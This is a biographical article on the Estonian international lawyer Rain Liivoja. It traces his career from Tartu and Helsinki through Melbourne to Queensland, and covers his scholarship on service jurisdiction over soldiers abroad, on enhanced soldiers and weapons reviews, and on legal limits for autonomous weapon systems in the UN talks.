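# Rain Liivoja: the career and work of an Estonian scholar of the law of war

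## Who is Rain Liivoja, and how did he become an international lawyer?

Rain Liivoja is an Estonian-born international lawyer who studies how law governs armed forces and the technology they use. He is Professor and Deputy Dean (Research) at the University of Queensland Law School in Brisbane and an adjunct professor at the University of Helsinki, according to *Professor Rain Liivoja*, a University of Queensland staff profile with publications up to October 2026. Much of his recent writing concerns artificial intelligence in warfare, a subject he came to after years of work on the much older question of whose courts should try a soldier who commits a crime abroad.

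### The law behind the work

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on how wars may be fought. It limits whom and what the parties may attack and which weapons they may use, and it protects prisoners, the wounded and civilians. Much of it is in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. The rest is customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law.

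An autonomous weapon system is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. States still dispute the exact wording of this definition. Military AI is a wider term for any military use of artificial intelligence, including decision-support software that is not itself a weapon, such as a program that suggests targets to an officer.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to check whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Lawyers call this check a legal review. Each state carries out its own, and no international body inspects the results.

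The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems also take place under the CCW, and since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) made up of CCW states has held them in Geneva. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can hold up an outcome that all the others want.

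### Tartu and Helsinki

Liivoja earned a Bachelor of Arts in Law from the University of Tartu in 2003 and then continued his studies in Helsinki. *Rain Liivoja*, a page from the Branco Weiss Fellowship, which later funded his research, lists three Helsinki degrees: a Master of Laws in public international law in 2004, a Licentiate of Laws in 2009 and a Doctor of Laws in 2011. The licentiate is an optional Nordic research degree between the master's and the doctorate, and it requires a thesis shorter than a doctoral one.

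The Queensland profile describes the same education a little differently. It omits the licentiate and the years, and lists two Helsinki master's degrees, one by coursework and one by research. The research master's is presumably the licentiate under a name familiar to Australian readers. The Queensland page is newer than the fellowship's. It runs to 2026, while the fellowship's page dates from 2019 or later, since it includes a grant that began that year.

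He was employed as a researcher for most of this time. His author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, lists him as a research fellow at Helsinki from 2006 to 2011. From 2008 to 2010 he also held a doctoral fellowship from a Finnish national graduate school called "Law in a Changing World". He was based at the Erik Castrén Institute of International Law and Human Rights, a Helsinki research institute with which he is still affiliated. It is named after a Finnish jurist who wrote a treatise on the law of war and neutrality. Liivoja also held an academic appointment at Tartu, but his profiles don't give the dates.

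Alongside his research, Liivoja was a visiting lecturer at the Riga Graduate School of Law in Latvia and, for several years, at Estonia's military college. The University of Queensland's *Associate Professor Rain Liivoja*, an older profile from his time in that rank (2018 to 2022), uses the name Estonian National Defence College. The current profile uses the college's later name, the Estonian Military Academy.

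His first publications dealt with the reach of criminal law. In 2005 he wrote, in Estonian, about whether Estonia could punish people who disturbed the wreck of the passenger ferry *Estonia*. The ship sank in the Baltic in 1994, killing 852 people, and lies outside any state's territorial waters, so an Estonian prosecutor would need a basis for jurisdiction other than where the act took place. The same year he and two co-authors described how Estonia had implemented the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The University of Queensland list of his works also contains three short pieces for *Õiguskeel*, an Estonian journal on legal language: one on the meaning of "ratification", one on treaties whose texts exist in several languages, and one on the difference between privilege, inviolability and immunity. A longer article, published in 2008 in the *International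 and Comparative Law Quarterly*, examined the clause of the UN Charter that gives duties under the Charter priority over duties under other treaties.

His profiles don't list the title of his doctoral thesis, but two articles published in 2010, near the end of his doctorate, suggest its subject. *The Criminal Jurisdiction of States* set out the general theory, and *Service Jurisdiction Under International Law*, listed in AustLII's *2010 Melbourne Journal of International Law*, applied it to armed forces. The last chapter of his 2017 book has the same title as the second article. The book's central idea therefore dates back at least to his doctorate, and he had been working on it for at least seven years when Cambridge University Press published the book. By then he had spent several years at the University of Melbourne.

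He kept his academic ties to Estonia after he left. While at Helsinki he helped edit the Martens Society's *Acta Societatis Martensis* (2007), an Estonian yearbook of international law. In 2012 he and Andres Saumets edited a volume on the law of armed conflict for Tartu University Press. His chapter, *Chivalry without a Horse*, traced the link between the knight's code of honour and the modern rules. In 2023 he sat on the international advisory committee of *Sõjateadlane*, the Estonian Journal of Military Studies.

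### Criminal jurisdiction over armed forces abroad

States routinely try their own soldiers, under their own law, for crimes they commit abroad. In *Criminal Jurisdiction over Armed Forces Abroad*, Liivoja (2017) examines why states do this and how far the practice extends. He argues that they are using a distinct kind of legal power, which he calls service jurisdiction, and that international law allows it.

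Liivoja's argument begins with jurisdiction, which here means a state's power to apply its criminal law to an act and to try the person who did it. He gives national law and international law a chapter each, because national law determines how far a state's criminal law reaches, while international law limits how far it may reach. Many parliaments claim less jurisdiction than international law would allow.

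Lawyers usually recognise five grounds on which a state may claim such power. The first is territory, because a crime disturbs public order where it happens, and the witnesses and evidence are normally there too. The second is the offender's nationality. *Jurisdiction of States*, an encyclopedia entry (Oxman, 2007), names the other three. Under the passive personality principle, a state acts because the victim is its national. The protective principle covers acts against the state's own security or vital interests, such as forging its currency. Universality allows any state to prosecute a few very grave crimes, even if it has no link to them. Liivoja had watched a case of this last kind from close by. In 2010 and 2011 he wrote for a Helsinki review about Finland's first genocide trial, in which a Finnish court tried a Rwandan for crimes in Rwanda.

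These grounds overlap, so several states may have a valid claim to the same case. Helenius (2015), in *The If, How, and When of Criminal Jurisdiction*, which cites Liivoja's 2010 primer, points out that a state with the power to punish is not obliged to use it. Deciding whether to use it calls for weighing interests.

Liivoja treats immunity separately, in a third chapter. A court without jurisdiction has no case to hear because the law it applies does not cover the act. When a defendant has immunity, the law does cover the act, but the court must not try him, usually out of respect for the foreign state he serves. For example, a visiting soldier who steals a car has broken the host country's law even if its courts cannot try him. His own state can waive his immunity, after which the local trial may go ahead, but nobody can waive a lack of jurisdiction.

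The scope of the immunity can be hard to define. The High Court of Australia's *Chow Hung Ching v The King* concerned immunity for visiting armed forces and a foreign labour corps present in Papua-New Guinea in 1948. The corps's members were under military discipline but, according to the headnote, were not part of the armed forces. People can therefore be under military discipline without belonging to the armed forces, which matters later for contractors.

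Liivoja then applies these tools to the jurisdiction that states claim. *Service Jurisdiction under National Law* (2017), the book's 58-page sixth chapter, compares national laws and shows how sweeping these claims are. He argues that they form a separate category, with its own scope and rationale.

The five ordinary grounds of jurisdiction do not cover every crime a soldier might commit abroad. Territory fails because a base abroad remains the host's territory. The victim is often a local, the offence seldom threatens the sending state's security, and a theft or a brawl is not grave enough for universal jurisdiction. Nationality comes closest and would be enough for most soldiers, but some states, including the United States and Luxembourg, have enlisted foreigners. A state may also make only limited use of nationality in its ordinary criminal law. Among other points, a comparison of twenty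 states by the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law, SICL (2017), examined whether the act must also be a crime where it happened and whether jurisdiction is restricted to certain types of crime. Australia's ordinary criminal law can leave even a serious crime abroad uncovered. Its military law reaches further and applies to people because they serve, whatever their nationality.

The phrase "Service jurisdiction" was already in official use. The UK government's *Jurisdiction and time limits* (2015), a chapter of guidance on British military law, uses it for the authority of the military justice system over service personnel, some former personnel and certain civilians. Liivoja's contribution is to treat service as a ground of jurisdiction in international law, equal in standing to the five familiar grounds.

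A sceptic could reply that the new category is unnecessary. If nationality covers nearly every soldier, a short exception for foreign recruits would be tidier than a sixth principle. The strength of this objection depends on how many people serve a state without being its nationals, and that number grows quickly once contractors are included. A sceptic could also object that states may claim a power without being entitled to it, because a claim supports a customary rule only if other states accept it. This objection is easier to dismiss, because the practice of host states supports Liivoja. They regularly sign agreements under which visiting forces try their own members, and those agreements would make little sense if the visitors' law could not lawfully apply.

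### A worked example: an assault abroad

Suppose that an Australian soldier stationed in another country goes to a bar off duty and punches a local man.

The host state has jurisdiction because the assault happened on its territory, but whether it can exercise that jurisdiction depends on the terms of the soldier's presence. Countries normally settle this in a status of forces agreement, a treaty on the legal position of visiting troops. The best-known model, the NATO agreement of 1951, lets both states prosecute acts that are crimes under both laws and sets out which state has priority. The sending state has priority if the offence arose from official duty or if the only victim was another member of its force. Otherwise the host does. On that model, the punch in the bar is a matter for the local courts unless the host gives up its priority.

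If the host country does leave the case to Australia, Australia needs a law that covers the act. Its ordinary criminal law generally does not extend to an assault on a foreigner in a foreign bar. Australia can instead exercise service jurisdiction, because its military law makes the assault a service offence that a military tribunal can try.

A real case unfolded in almost the same way, but with a more serious charge. In *Re Colonel Aird; Ex parte Alpert* (2004), which Liivoja cites in his later work on military justice, the High Court of Australia considered a soldier accused of rape in Thailand. No civilian court in Australia could try him, and the alleged act was an offence against Australian law only because of two sections of the military discipline statute. The Thai authorities had taken no action, perhaps because the complaint went to the soldier's superiors and never to them. The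 judges had to decide whether the Australian Parliament could make such conduct triable before a military tribunal. They considered whether the offence was sufficiently connected to military service, and a majority held that Parliament had this power.

If the soldier in the bar were instead a New Zealander serving in the Australian army, jurisdiction based on nationality would belong to New Zealand, which has no part in the deployment and may never hear of the assault. Australia would still have jurisdiction based on his service, since it sent him there, commands him and can bring him back for trial.

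The practical case for service jurisdiction is strongest in UN peacekeeping missions. Agreements for such missions commonly give the sending state the exclusive right to prosecute its soldiers. If that state's criminal law ended at its own border, nobody could try a soldier who committed a crime on the mission. The soldiers' immunity abroad is therefore tolerable only if a court at home has the power to try them.

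### Contractors and military courts

Private military contractors, the companies and individuals whom governments hire for guarding, logistics or training in war zones, fit badly into the older categories. In a legal opinion, Rothwell (2018) singles out contractors who have no regular attachment to the armed forces, carry weapons for more than personal self-defence and take some part in the conflict. Because they are there for money, they risk being classed as mercenaries, who have no right to combatant or prisoner-of-war status. That classification also depends on other conditions, such as whether they were specially recruited to fight in the conflict.

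The practical difficulty is who will prosecute them. In 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater opened fire in Baghdad, and FBI investigators concluded that they had killed 14 Iraqis without cause. It took until October 2014 for an American jury to convict four of the guards.

Liivoja argues that service jurisdiction offers a basis for extending national criminal law to contractors who serve the state. If a state may apply its law to soldiers because they serve it, a contractor who does comparable work for that state has much the same relation to it, whatever the contractor's nationality. This reasoning would not cover a guard whom a mining company hires to protect its own site.

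It also leaves open which court should hear the case. The Blackwater guards faced a civilian court. Britain has used military courts, and in October 2010 a British court martial jailed two Scottish civilians over an attack in Iraq. Military courts can travel with the force and sit near the witnesses. But they belong to a chain of command that the civilian never joined, and a defendant may reasonably doubt their independence. Liivoja took up the problem in a 2016 chapter, *Trying Civilian Contractors in Military Courts: A Necessary Evil?* He had already written on the regulation of the private security industry in 2012, including a study of Australian law with Tim McCormack, then a colleague at Melbourne.

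These questions belong to the wider field of military justice, the separate system of offences, courts and punishments for members of armed forces. Liivoja wrote the chapter on it for *The Oxford Handbook of Criminal Law* (2014). The University of Queensland also lists a 2012 submission he wrote with Alison Duxbury and Matthew Groves to an Australian Senate inquiry into a bill for a new military court. In 2016 he and three co-authors surveyed military justice from the Asia-Pacific. He contributed chapters on international human rights law and the accountability of commanders to a 2021 compendium on the human rights of armed forces personnel, which include the right to a fair trial.

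He has continued to write about military justice since turning to weapons technology. In 2025 he and Duxbury published *Civilian or Military Justice?*, a chapter on criminal offences by members of defence forces, in a volume of essays in honour of Groves. The case for a military trial is much weaker for a crime committed at home, where civilian police and courts are nearby, than it was for the soldier in Thailand.

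## How did his research turn to military technology at Melbourne?

Liivoja moved from Helsinki to the University of Melbourne in 2011. The Conversation lists his posts there as research fellow (2011–2013), senior research fellow (2013–2014) and senior lecturer (2014–2017).

Liivoja's research turned to military technology gradually. The chapters he published in 2013 still dealt with military honour, universal jurisdiction and the attempts of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to prosecute Soviet-era crimes, and his book on service jurisdiction did not appear until 2017. But in 2013 the Australian Research Council, a government body, also began to fund a project on new military technology by Liivoja, Tim McCormack and Bob Mathews. Mathews, a defence scientist, had written with McCormack in 1999 about the influence of humanitarian principles on arms control negotiations.

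Research Link Australia, a database of grants and publications, lists the grant as A$316,000, running from June 2013 to March 2018. The Branco Weiss Fellowship page lists the dates as 2013–2016. The database entry is probably newer, since it includes publications from 2023, and its later end date may reflect an extension. Liivoja also co-directed Melbourne's Programme on the Regulation of Emerging Military Technologies, and in 2015 he obtained a research agreement with the Australian Department of Defence.

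In 2016 he and McCormack published the *Routledge Handbook of the Law of Armed Conflict*, which they edited together. Liivoja also co-wrote two adjoining chapters. He wrote one with McCormack and Kobi Leins on emerging technologies of warfare, and the other with Nelleke van Amstel on private military and security companies, a subject he had worked on earlier.

The Branco Weiss Fellowship, a Swiss award for early-career researchers, supported him from 2014 to 2019 and took his work into military bioscience, particularly techniques that raise or degrade soldiers' performance. He planned the project in four stages. He would first map the existing law, covering human rights, public health, environmental and international criminal law as well as the law of armed conflict. Next he would identify the techniques most likely to strain that law. He would then assess closely whether each one broke a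 rule or made it hard to say who was responsible for keeping one. Finally, he would judge whether the law was adequate and propose amendments. The University of Queensland's newer profile dates the same funding to 2018–2021, presumably because it counts only the part he held after moving to Brisbane.

### Technology and the history of the law

New weapons regularly prompt calls for new rules. In the years before 2016, campaigners and commentators proposed a Geneva Convention for cyber war and bans on armed drones and autonomous weapon systems. International lawyers usually responded by asking whether the existing law was good enough. Liivoja points out in *Technological change and the evolution of the law of war* (2016), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, that these lawyers had paid far less attention to how the law had dealt with earlier inventions. The article appeared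 online on 25 October 2016, in an issue dated 2015.

He sees two obstacles to learning from that history. One is that few lawyers have studied it seriously. Lawyers tend to begin their accounts in the 1860s, with the Lieber Code for Union troops in the American Civil War (1863), the first Geneva Convention (1864) and the St Petersburg Declaration against exploding bullets (1868). Liivoja calls this an "origin myth". Restraints on weapons are much older. A Church council condemned the crossbow in 1139, and Liivoja had discussed crossbows and poison in his 2012 chapter on chivalry. Starting in 1863 leaves out the arrival of gunpowder and several centuries of evidence about how new weapons affect the rules.

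The other obstacle is that historians disagree about how far technology shapes war. If it is the main force, each major invention should eventually disrupt the law. If politics and military organisation matter more, a weapon may exist for a long time before anyone regulates it, and the law will change when states' interests or public attitudes do.

The examples in the article fit the second view better. Landmines are centuries old, yet states agreed detailed treaty rules on them only in 1980 and a ban on anti-personnel mines only in 1997. But states banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had brought them into general use. Nuclear weapons changed strategy more than either, but the nuclear powers kept them largely outside the new rules. When Britain and the United States signed Additional Protocol I, they declared that its new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons, and several allies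 later took the same position. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

The treaties on poison gas show how a rule's wording affects what it covers. In 1899 states promised not to use projectiles whose object was to spread asphyxiating gases. At Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it, so they used no projectile. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of gas however an army delivered it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and defined a chemical weapon largely by the intended purpose of a toxic chemical. A rule this general survives changes in technology better than one that names a device, but it leaves states more room to argue about what it covers.

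Liivoja also cites a bleaker reading of this history, that states give up only weapons they can do without. The mine ban is some evidence against this, because armies had used anti-personnel mines in enormous numbers. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban.

### One soldier and a stimulant

Unlike most of these technologies, which soldiers use, human enhancement changes the soldiers themselves. In his book review *New Technologies Symposium*, Liivoja (2019) describes enhancement as biomedical intervention that improves a human capability beyond what health requires.

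The definition depends on a line between enhancement and treatment, and Liivoja uses eyesight to show how uncertain that line is. Average vision is 20/20, though some people naturally see better. Suppose two people have eye surgery, one starting with below-average 20/40 vision and the other with 20/20, and both end up with 20/10, which is well above average. Liivoja leaves open whether the surgeon has enhanced both of them or only the second. He thinks predictions that a class of super-soldiers will disrupt military life are unlikely to come true in the short or medium term.

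Stimulants are a less exotic case. American, British and German forces gave their men amphetamines in the Second World War. Suppose an army doctor gives a healthy soldier a stimulant to keep him awake through a two-day operation. If this makes the soldier a weapon, a means of warfare or a method of warfare, Article 36 requires a legal review before the army adopts the practice, and other restrictions on weapons may also apply. Most enhancements directly affect only the person who receives them, so it is not obvious why weapons law should cover them. Nextgov's *Could human enhancement turn soldiers into weapons that violate international law?* (2013) raised the problem five years before Liivoja and Luke Chircop answered it.

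Liivoja and Chircop's article "Are Enhanced Warfighters Weapons, Means, or Methods of Warfare?" appeared in volume 94 of *International Law Studies* (2018) as part of a group of papers called the "Melbourne Forum on Emerging Technologies". They first consider whether an enhanced soldier, or the drug used, is a biological agent under the Biological Weapons Convention, which could make the enhancement illegal outright. In *Enhanced Warfighters* (2013), Lin, Mehlman and Abney had asked whether enhancements could count as biological weapons, because the convention does not clearly define the term. Liivoja and Chircop reject the idea, since a stimulant neither infects nor poisons the enemy.

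They also deny that the soldier is a weapon in the ordinary sense. A weapon is an instrument that someone uses, whereas a person on stimulants still makes moral choices. Their test, which Moulin quotes in *No More Humans?*, is whether the soldier keeps "the ability to exercise free will". They would be willing to call him a weapon only if a technique erased that ability and made him "a mere automaton". Lin, Mehlman and Abney had preferred to say that all humans are weapons, because nobody can identify when a person with more and more machine parts becomes a robot. But even without a precise boundary, a soldier on stimulants is clearly not a robot.

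"Means of warfare" is a looser category, and states define it differently. Britain treats it as much the same as "weapons". The American definition that Moulin cites covers a weapon and its related equipment and personnel, so read literally, it would include any soldier who operates a weapon, drugged or not. Liivoja and Chircop instead ask whether the person is integrated with the weapon. A pill does not connect a soldier to his rifle, so by that test a drugged soldier is not a means of warfare either.

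A method of warfare is a way of fighting, such as a tactic. Giving one tired sentry a tablet to stay awake would hardly count, but a plan that depended on keeping a whole brigade awake for two days would come closer, particularly under the German definition, which covers concepts and doctrines for military operations. Liivoja and Chircop accept that enhanced soldiers could count as means or methods of warfare in at least some hypothetical scenarios.

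For the single soldier, the answer to each question is no, so Article 36 does not apply. A legal review would probably have approved the drug anyway, because it does no direct harm to the enemy. But reviewers would also have had reason to ask whether a soldier who has not slept for two days can still tell a civilian from a fighter, and without a review the army must ask that at some other point.

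### Brain-computer interfaces

The answer changes when a soldier controls a weapon through a brain-computer interface, a device that reads neural activity and turns it into commands. Liivoja and Chircop argue that if the device relies on implanted electrodes, soldier and weapon are so hard to separate that the soldier becomes part of the weapon system and of a means of warfare. Moulin objects that they consider too few kinds of device, since some interfaces are only partly invasive and some stimulate the brain as well as read it. Heather Harrison Dinniss and Jann Kleffner had argued in 2016 that one could still distinguish the person from the technology, in which case a state could review the device alone.

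Liivoja doubts that reviewing the device alone would work. A traditional legal review treats a weapon as having fixed technical characteristics. If the operator's brain is part of the system, the system's performance will vary from one operator to the next. A state would have to decide whether testing one soldier is enough or it needs a representative sample, and existing practice does not settle this.

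In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) agrees that the operator becomes a means of warfare but gives more weight to whether he makes a conscious decision. In one scenario, a soldier fires a remote machine gun by imagining that he is pressing a button. In the other, he watches a rapid series of images, and the gun fires when the computer detects his brain's reaction to a target, before he is aware of seeing it. Koecke concludes that the second is unlawful because the soldier cannot meaningfully control it. Her distinction is more useful than one based on surgery, because an implant may respond to a deliberate command and a scalp sensor could in principle pick up an unconscious reaction.

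The classification of enhanced soldiers remains unsettled. In *Super Soldiers*, Sharma and Jha (2025) still write that an augmented soldier may be a new means or method of warfare. Shereshevsky argues instead that international law should mostly treat enhanced soldiers like any others.

### What the enemy may do, and what captors owe

Enhancement also raises questions about the soldier's own protection. The law of armed conflict prohibits weapons and methods of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. In a 2020 paper, Liivoja argued that this rule should cover how someone uses a weapon as well as its built-in properties. On his reading, it is unlawful to use a weapon knowing it will cause such suffering in the circumstances. This matters for enhancement because the same weapon may affect an altered body differently.

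He had raised a related problem in 2018, in a reply to an article by Eisenstein and colleagues on treatment that soldiers receive before an injury to limit its effects. Liivoja asked whether, if one side makes its soldiers harder to kill, the other may use more injurious weapons against them, and whether an army would need its soldiers' consent to such treatment.

A captured soldier who has been taking performance-enhancing drugs may go into withdrawal, but he has no duty to tell his captors what he took. Liivoja understands Harrison Dinniss to suggest that the captors might have to send the prisoner home at once. Liivoja doubts this, because a prisoner who withholds information his doctors need may have to accept the consequences.

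### When doctors enhance soldiers

The law of armed conflict specially protects military medical personnel only if they work exclusively on certain medical duties, such as treating the wounded and sick or preventing disease. In an article for the *Medical Law Review*, published online in October 2017 and in print in 2018, Liivoja argues that enhancement, such as prescribing stimulants to soldiers, is not one of those duties. Medical staff who carry out enhancement that harms the enemy therefore lose their special protection.

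*Requirement to provide medical care to one's own forces*, a blog post published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains what this loss would mean. Liivoja almost certainly wrote it, since its author mentions having made the argument about enhancement more fully elsewhere. He distinguishes losing special protection from becoming a lawful target. If a doctor commits an act harmful to the enemy outside his humanitarian duties, the enemy no longer has to safeguard him or let him carry on working. Whether the enemy may also attack him depends on his status without the special protection. A military doctor becomes an ordinary combatant, whom the enemy may target, while a civilian doctor becomes an ordinary civilian, who may be targeted only if he takes a direct part in hostilities.

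Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law, argues that medical personnel lose their protection only through conduct that amounts to direct participation in hostilities, though he admits this is a minority view. Handing a soldier a tablet the night before an operation would probably not qualify, but it could be enough under the majority view, which Liivoja shares.

Liivoja's position also makes a doctor's safety depend on the uncertain line between treatment and enhancement. Helping a wounded soldier recover is a protected function even if he then returns to the fighting. A reader of the blog asked about a physiotherapist who accompanies soldiers on marches to correct their gait. The reply was that treating an injury would be protected work, but improving the performance of fit soldiers would not. The eye surgeon has the same problem with her two patients, since she would have to know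 before operating which procedure counts as treatment.

An army could avoid the difficulty by leaving enhancement to doctors it has not formally assigned to medical duties. Some states already deploy medically trained soldiers without that assignment, but those soldiers have no special protection, even while treating the wounded.

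## What has he led at Queensland, and whom has he advised?

Liivoja joined the University of Queensland as an associate professor in 2018 and became a full professor in 2023. By May 2022 he was also Deputy Dean (Research), in charge of the law school's research, and he still held that post in December 2026. In Brisbane he finished his fellowship on military bioscience, but he soon spent more time on autonomous machines. A large defence grant was a major reason for the change.

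### Defence money for law and ethics

In December 2017 the Australian government announced the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, which was to work with companies and universities to develop autonomous machines for the armed forces. It had A$50 million to spend over seven years, according to Griffith University's *Griffith in first Defence Cooperative Research Centre* (2017). Such machines include weapons, driverless vehicles, crewless boats and aircraft that navigate by themselves.

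Part of the money funded a programme on the legal and ethical limits of these systems, led jointly by Liivoja and Jai Galliott of the University of New South Wales in Canberra. It was worth A$9 million over five years, according to the University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019). That was nearly a fifth of the centre's announced budget and about 28 times the grant Liivoja had shared at Melbourne, although two universities shared it. Queensland called it the biggest investment anywhere in the social dimension of military robotics, but gave no figures for other countries. The university's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems* lists it as running from January 2019 to June 2024, slightly longer than planned.

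### The Law and the Future of War group

A research group called Law and the Future of War carried out Queensland's part of the programme. The university gives no founding date, but Liivoja was the group's research lead by 2019. Its partners were the defence research centre, the Canberra university and the Melbourne programme on emerging military technologies that he had co-directed before he moved. The group studies how law "constrains, enables or ignores" technological change in security matters, according to the University of Queensland's *Law and the Future of War*.

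Simon McKenzie was a research fellow in the group by October 2019, and Tim McFarland was one by September 2020. Eve Massingham and Lauren Sanders were senior research fellows. The university also lists Damian Copeland, a colonel who later chaired the Australian military's expert meetings on legal reviews.

Much of their writing concerned subjects other than weapons. McKenzie, for example, asked when an uncrewed vessel counts as a ship. This matters because the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its commissioned commander and its crew, and gives warships immunity from other states' jurisdiction. A navy that takes everyone off a patrol boat may therefore change the boat's legal status. Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie returned to the problem in a 2022 article on the legal requirement for command. Massingham also wrote about military aircraft that fly without radio contact, and McKenzie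 about how autonomous machines affect the military's duties under workplace safety law.

Most of these papers came with a short policy brief, according to the University of Queensland's *Research Papers*, so the group was evidently writing for officials as well as other academics. In 2023 the group published two versions of a report on what states had told the GGE about legal reviews. Its members also taught two postgraduate courses, one on the law of armed conflict and one on technology and national security.

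The group's podcast, also called Law and the Future of War, probably reached more people than the articles did. Sanders and McKenzie edit and produce it, and it had 95 episodes by October 2025. Liivoja was a guest on the episode *The Law of Armed Conflict and New Technology*, where he and McKenzie discussed the role of pragmatism in the law's development. The defence programme ended in June 2024, and the next month the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security took over publishing the podcast from the University of Queensland.

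### The Asia-Pacific Institute, and what remains of the group

Liivoja has helped to run the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which describes its purpose as advancing national and international law as a means to lasting security, including "human security", the safety of people rather than of states. He appears as its Chairperson in an older Queensland profile, written after he became a professor in 2023, and as a Director in the profile the university was using by August 2026. He is also General Editor of the institute's information portal on legal reviews.

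Some of the group's work has moved there along with the podcast. The university published the reports of the first two expert meetings on legal reviews of autonomous weapon systems, in 2023 and 2024. The institute published the report of the third, which Copeland and Liivoja wrote in 2025.

It is less clear whether the research group is still active. A 2025 profile from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, describes Liivoja as the group's leader, but his Queensland staff profile did not mention the group in December 2026. In November 2026, the University of Queensland still had a staff page for the group, which listed six people, with Liivoja first. He was the only one with a regular university post. Massingham and McKenzie had honorary positions, Sanders was an adjunct, and Copeland and McFarland had no university title. The latest event on the group's website dates from September 2022 and its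 latest reports from 2024.

The group therefore exists in name, and Liivoja presumably still leads it, since nobody has announced a successor. But it no longer looks like a working team with staff and a budget. Its former members still work together. In 2025, for example, the United Nations published a guide to implementing the CCW that Sanders wrote with Liivoja and Penny Saultry.

### Advising the Australian government

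Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade made Liivoja a Visiting Legal Fellow for 2022–2023. The scheme is meant to get the department's lawyers talking to academics about new questions in international law. According to the University of Queensland's *Associate Professor Rain Liivoja appointed as Visiting Legal Fellow with DFAT* (2022), fellows give lectures and join workshops, and the department may invite them to international conferences. The university expected him to be useful to the department's branches for international law, arms control and cyber policy.

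He and his group also dealt regularly with the Department of Defence and the Attorney-General's Department, and worked closely with officials on the expert meetings on legal reviews. The Australian Defence Force's legal directorate convened the second meeting in Sydney in April 2024, and experts from eight states attended, including New Zealand and Norway. Liivoja and four colleagues wrote the report, and *Weapons* (2024), a post on a law blog, quotes it. In August 2024 Australia submitted a working paper on the meetings to the GGE, so the academics had helped to produce material that their government could use in a negotiation.

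He also contributed to a submission to the parliamentary subcommittee that examined the Department of Defence's annual report for 2022–2023.

Outside Australia, he has advised the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands started in 2023 to propose norms for military AI. HCSS lists him as one of the commission's experts. In 2025 the commission published his policy note on how its principles relate to existing international law.

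### For whom did he go to Geneva?

HCSS's profile also mentions that Liivoja has served on "governmental and academic delegations" to meetings on arms control and the law of armed conflict, including the GGE, but it doesn't name the governments. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *List of participants* (2019) includes him in the Estonian delegation as an adviser to the Estonian Ministry of Defence, and again as the University of Queensland's only representative. He was not among the twelve people in Australia's delegation that year.

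The list covers two sessions, one in March and one in August, and doesn't show which he attended in which capacity. He may have represented Estonia at one and his university at the other. No public list seems to record his delegation for any year but 2019, and the web page of documents for the 2024 sessions from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, doesn't include a list of participants. Australia could have included him in its delegation during his fellowship at the foreign ministry, but this is unconfirmed.

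He has kept going to Geneva. The University of Queensland's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems*, an article from about the time of that fellowship, describes him as travelling to the UN there twice a year, which matches the GGE's usual two sessions.

A government delegate speaks and negotiates on behalf of a state. Academic observers can listen, talk to delegates and organise discussions alongside the meeting, but they have no part in the consensus. In 2026 the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to the United Nations' *Provisional agenda*. In practice, delegates argue over the wording of paragraphs that might one day go into a treaty. Even a small delegation can block a sentence, so it needs somebody who can tell what effect the sentence would have. The other three Estonians on the 2019 list were diplomats at the country's mission in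 Geneva, who had many other subjects to cover, so Liivoja was presumably there as the specialist.

Estonia's statement in March 2019 gives an idea of the work. Estonia (2019) agreed that people must keep ultimate control over the use of force, but denied that any separate rule of international law requires this. It saw human control as a practical way to ensure that existing rules are followed. It also rejected the argument that autonomous weapon systems are inherently indiscriminate because they cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The law binds states and people, it argued, so the test is whether an operator can use the weapon lawfully. The statement ends with praise for an Australian working paper on the stages at which people can exercise control.

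An international lawyer clearly helped write this text, and Liivoja is an obvious candidate. But it is unsigned, and a delegate helps present his government's position whether or not he would put it the same way himself.

### Journals, societies and the Red Cross

For several years Liivoja was Co-Editor-in-Chief of the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*, which covers the law of armed conflict. He signed an editorial there in 2024 with Russell Buchan and Emily Crawford, and the three edited a book, *Law, Language, and Warfare*, the following year. HCSS's 2025 profile lists him as Co-Editor-in-Chief, but the Queensland profiles from August and December 2026 do not, so he has probably stepped down.

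Liivoja is no longer a fellow at the Lieber Institute for Law and Land Warfare, part of the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains American army officers. He was a Senior Fellow there by May 2022, and HCSS listed him as a current fellow in 2025, but by August 2026 Queensland listed the fellowship among his past appointments. An earlier biography on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, also lists him as a board member of the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, but none of the later profiles mentions that role.

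In December 2026 he was also Vice President (Australia) of the Australian and New Zealand Society of International Law, a post that does not appear in the 2025 profile, and Deputy Chair of the Australian Red Cross's council for Queensland. He had held the Red Cross office in 2025, when the council was called an advisory board. His connection with the Red Cross goes back much further and has mostly involved teaching people about the law of armed conflict. The organisation has a formal role in spreading knowledge of the Geneva Conventions, and soldiers are one of its main audiences, so this work is compatible with his military contacts.

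### Defence funding and independence

Liivoja welcomes outsiders in arms control. In his university's article on autonomous systems, he said that every discussion of arms control now involves campaign groups, think tanks and universities, and he called this broader range of people "a good thing". An academic can bring knowledge that a small foreign ministry lacks and can criticise a proposal without causing a diplomatic incident. Both contributions are less useful if the academic depends on one of the parties.

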